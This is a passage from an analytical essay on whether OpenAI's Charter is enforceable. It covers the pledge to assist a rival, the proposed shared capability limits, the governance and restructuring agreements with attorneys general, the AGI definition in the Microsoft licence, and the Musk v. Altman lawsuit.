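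The proposal of 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, went further. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI favours Pachocki's perplexity measure for tracking progress and would tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

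| | Assist pledge, 2018 | *Our principles*, April 2026 | Shared limits, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A trusted rival nears AGI before OpenAI | Serious problems remain unsolved | A model reaches an agreed threshold |
| Who holds back | OpenAI | OpenAI, in cooperation with others | Every developer that accepts the limits |
| Until when | No end given | The problems are sufficiently solved | The developer shows adequate safeguards |
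| Help for a rival | Yes | Joint work on the problems | None promised |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI argues for shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind careless ones. It says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". In the pledge, OpenAI had agreed to stop competing altogether, provided that the laboratory that overtook it was careful too. Altman and Brockman also write that competition, from a commercial standpoint, drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They could reasonably want both competition and limits, but that position is hard to reconcile with a plan for OpenAI to leave the field.

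*Racing to the Precipice* illustrates why shared limits would be better than the pledge in a close race. In its model, two exactly level teams take no precautions, and the pledge does not help because neither team is ahead. If an agreement kept both at a safety level of 0.8, the winner's AI would work four times out of five.

That agreement would be hard to maintain. With enmity of 0.2 and an equal chance of winning, each team would value it at 0.72, with 0.40 coming from its own possible success and 0.32 from the other's. A team that secretly cut its safety to 0.79 would be certain to win, raising its expected value to 0.79. The other team, expecting this, would cut its own safety a little further. An agreement without inspections could therefore fail even between two companies that largely trust each other, so the lack of anyone to check compliance is a serious gap in OpenAI's proposal.

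Perplexity would be difficult to use for inspections while different laboratories' scores are hard to compare. The companies would need a common test that nobody could train for and an outside party to run it. In his September proposal, Altman at least envisaged countries verifying compliance.

The limits could also make the pledge harder to use. If several laboratories have to wait at the same threshold, those behind can catch up while the leader works on its safeguards, which would leave no rival clearly ahead of OpenAI. This would do no harm as long as the limit held. If it failed, several laboratories would enter the last stage of the race nearly tied, and OpenAI would have no clear leader to assist.

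## What force the Charter had

The Charter does not say who would enforce it, and neither did OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits. In 2018 Altman pointed to public pressure: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes this remark and also accuses OpenAI of coercing departing employees into agreements not to criticise it. Such agreements would weaken public pressure, because outsiders learn much of what they know about a laboratory from its former employees. Anyone who wanted to enforce the Charter by other means needed authority inside the company, a contract with it or the right to sue it.

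### Pay and staff reviews

For a time, the Charter affected what OpenAI's employees earned. Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that the Charter was "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it".

Most of the Charter concerns decisions that only leaders can make. An engineer cannot honour the pledge to assist a rival or decide how much OpenAI publishes, so a manager could presumably grade an employee only on general matters, such as care over safety or willingness to cooperate. Staff had no comparable way to hold OpenAI to the Charter. Insiders told the New Yorker in 2026 that the Charter no longer guided the company. If they were right, grading staff on it did not keep it influential.

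Employees' one strong means of pressure was to leave together. In November 2023 they threatened to do so unless Altman returned, although one of the directors who had dismissed him said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the staff and Microsoft as "superstakeholders", whose large stakes in future profits push a company towards making money even when its structure restrains ordinary shareholders. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers rejected a similar claim about the employees' motives as "outrageous". Whatever the employees' motives, the directors, who had the legal power to put the mission first, could not sustain Altman's dismissal for a week.

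### The OpenAI LP paperwork

When OpenAI launched OpenAI LP in March 2019, it announced that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The agreements began with large purple boxes that warned signers of this.

OpenAI LP later became a limited liability company with similar terms. A May 2025 follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain quotes the company's operating agreement, which put the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

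These papers mainly protected OpenAI from its investors. If OpenAI had stopped competing in 2021 and sent its researchers to help a rival, an investor who lost $10 million as a result might have accused the managers of wasting the company's assets. The managers could have pointed to the purple box in response. But neither the rival nor the public had signed the papers, and the investors and employees who had signed them stood to lose money if anyone enforced the Charter, so they had little reason to try.

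OpenAI also adopted a rule that put into practice the Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule was much more specific than the promise, so anyone with the board's records could check whether the directors had followed it. But OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

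### Who can sue on behalf of humanity

The Charter's fiduciary duty is to humanity, which makes it harder to enforce than a duty to one person. If a trustee spends a child's inheritance, the child can sue, and a court can work out the loss. But people disagree about what would benefit humanity, and hardly anyone could show a loss different from everyone else's.

A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purposes. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies in this case as "all of humanity". Those beneficiaries therefore rely on an attorney general elected by Delaware's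 voters and on another in California, where OpenAI has charitable assets. Musk asked California for permission to sue in the state's name, but it refused in April 2025.

An attorney general is mainly concerned with the purpose stated in a charity's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's original purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's amended articles of 23 April 2020, which give the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", the Charter's mission without its definition of AGI. The mission had legal force because it was also in the certificate, which did not include the principles under the Charter's four headings.

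Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could enforce the Charter's principles. The company's operating agreement put the Charter ahead of profit, the nonprofit's board had full control of the company, and the attorneys general could act against the board if it failed in its duties. The argument is sound in flagrant cases, such as directors knowingly ignoring the Charter to pay investors more. It is weaker in ordinary cases, because the directors would interpret the Charter themselves and nothing in it stops them from amending it.

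### The definition of AGI in the Microsoft licence

The Charter's definition of AGI mattered more commercially than its promises, because Microsoft's rights depended on when AGI arrived. The 2019 deal covered only "pre-AGI" technologies. Using the Charter's definition of AGI, OpenAI promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity instead of investors.

Microsoft had good reason to want a clearer definition of AGI than the Charter's. If OpenAI had declared AGI under the Charter's definition, the two companies could have spent years in court over what counts as "most" work. Their 2023 agreement reportedly set a threshold of $100 billion instead, which Willison, citing The Information, traces to the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors could receive.

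A model could meet one test without meeting the other. It might meet the financial test by running an enormously profitable advertising business, even if it didn't outperform people at most jobs. It might meet only the Charter's test if it did most jobs better than people but competitors sold the same service for almost nothing.

When OpenAI and Microsoft added the panel of experts in October 2025, they also limited how long Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Fortune (2025) reported that those rights would last until AGI was verified or until 2030, whichever came first.

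OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged, but on 27 April they announced terms that no longer depended on it. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would give up control and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. More than 30 experts and former employees, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

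Their letter distinguishes building AGI from ensuring that it benefits everyone. They argue that OpenAI's charitable purpose is the second, and that the assist pledge describes a situation in which pursuing that purpose would require OpenAI to stop building. The nonprofit's directors could choose to stop even if investors lost everything, and an attorney general could act if the directors put profit first. The directors of an independent PBC would have to consider shareholders' interests, and the public could not sue them.

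The signatories concluded that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI needed investors to stay ahead of China, since it could help another American laboratory instead. They asked the attorneys general to find out whether the new company would recommit to the Charter, and whether OpenAI considered any other leading laboratory to be aligned with its mission.

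The letter argued more convincingly against the new structure than for the old one. Even under full nonprofit control, OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a veto over mergers in 2019. The letter concedes that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them.

According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that any changes would help the public benefit from AI. The spokesperson said the company would have the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", but would also support a nonprofit. The group answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic. The spokesperson did not address the Charter's pledge to assist a rival in the statement.

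On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its lawyers gave a fuller defence ten days later, in response to a separate petition from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. They said many investors had refused to invest under the old structure, and others had made their funding conditional on changing it. Without that money, they argued, AGI might end up in the hands of companies with no charitable mission. They also denied that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets, which were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the company and still belonged to the nonprofit.

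The lawyers cited the Charter for the mission, the definition of AGI and the need to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but not for the assist pledge. They also quoted OpenAI's notice to investors that its "duty to [the] mission . . . take[s] precedence" over profit. In the operating agreement's version of that sentence, the omitted words refer to the Charter's principles. The cut removed the part that had given the Charter contractual force, though the lawyers may only have been shortening a long sentence.

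### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The restructuring preserved both the mission and the Charter, but it gave the mission much stronger protection than the Charter, as the terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) show.

| | Mission | Charter |
|---|---|---|
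| Where the text is | Certificates of incorporation of the nonprofit and the PBC | OpenAI's website |
| Nonprofit's written approval before the PBC changes it | Required | No such term |
| 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change | Required | No such term |
| Role in safety and security decisions | The only thing the PBC's directors may consider | No separate role |

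OpenAI agreed with California that its public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The commitment to Delaware was firmer, because the PBC committed to "using the principles" in the Charter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. A company that kept the Charter online but ignored it would not meet Delaware's condition, though it could argue that it had done what California asked.

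California's memorandum also refers to the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI deleted the pledge to assist a rival from that page, the attorney general could argue that the agreement referred to the text as it stood in October 2025, while OpenAI could argue that it referred to whatever the page contained. A court in San Francisco would have to decide which reading was correct.

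Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners agreed that it was important, but said the assist pledge would legally bind the PBC only if its certificate of incorporation included the pledge, which it does not. The concession still had some value, because OpenAI had now made a commitment about the Charter to two governments.

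OpenAI's conduct since then has raised a question about that commitment. The company now refers to Altman's five principles of April 2026 instead of the Charter. *Our structure*, its public description of the new arrangement, mentions the mission but not the Charter.

The mission's stronger protection may still cover the assist pledge. On "safety and security" issues, the PBC's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI placed the pledge under "Long-term safety" and justified it by the need for time to take precautions, so a decision to stop competing could reasonably count as a safety issue. The company could answer that leaving a market is a business decision, in which directors may weigh shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". It asked the company to confirm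 in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the pledge, and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. No known evidence shows as clearly that the Charter has had practical force since 2020.

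For decisions outside safety and security, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, mainly has the power to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC). Only significant shareholders can sue a PBC's board for neglecting its public benefit. The Foundation, with 26 percent of the shares, would presumably qualify, but Not For Private Gain found no reported case of such a suit. As of September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have to decide whether to sue a board they belonged to.

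### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit seemed the best chance of a court ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the $38 million he had donated into a for-profit business worth $800 billion. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money he gave for a particular charitable purpose.

Musk had three years to bring that claim and sued in August 2024, so the claim would be too late if the three years had begun before August 2021. He said the breach was complete, or at least known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its caps on profit. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

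The nine jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, they found that the claims were too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's account to be untrue. That overstates the verdict, because the jury decided only when the claims arose and not whether they were right.

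Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. No appeals court is known to have ruled by December 2026.

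Even if the court had decided the case on the merits, it might have said little about the Charter. The central question would have been whether the founders' communications with Musk when they set up OpenAI created a charitable trust. Musk's direct donations ended before OpenAI published the Charter, so he could not have relied on it when he made them.

Former employees had a better claim to have relied on the Charter. In April 2025 twelve of them asked the court for permission to file a brief, which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted for them (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they argued that removing the nonprofit's control would contradict OpenAI's "charter commitments" and betray the people who had joined because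 of those commitments. They were asking only to advise the court, not to enforce the Charter on their own behalf. A month later OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief in their letter to California because it praised the structure OpenAI had created in 2019.

### Which sentences anyone could enforce

An attorney general could enforce the mission because it is in the certificate of incorporation. But the mission is so broad that directors could defend almost any decision as good for humanity in the long run. The promise to minimise conflicts of interest became enforceable only where OpenAI turned it into specific rules, such as the limits on which directors could vote.

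Nobody could have enforced the publishing forecast, because it was a prediction rather than a promise. The Charter did promise to provide public goods, but OpenAI could keep that promise with a free version of ChatGPT or a single paper on safety testing.

The pledge to assist a rival is also a promise, but anyone trying to enforce it would have to prove that the rival met conditions the Charter leaves undefined and that OpenAI owed that rival a particular form of help.

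An attorney general would have a real case only if OpenAI's own records settled those questions. For example, board minutes might show that the directors considered a rival trustworthy, put its chance of building AGI within two years at 70 percent, and voted to keep competing because standing down would cost shareholders too much. The attorney general could then argue that the directors had put profit before the mission on a matter of safety. A court might remove them, but it would be much less likely to order OpenAI's engineers to work for a competitor.
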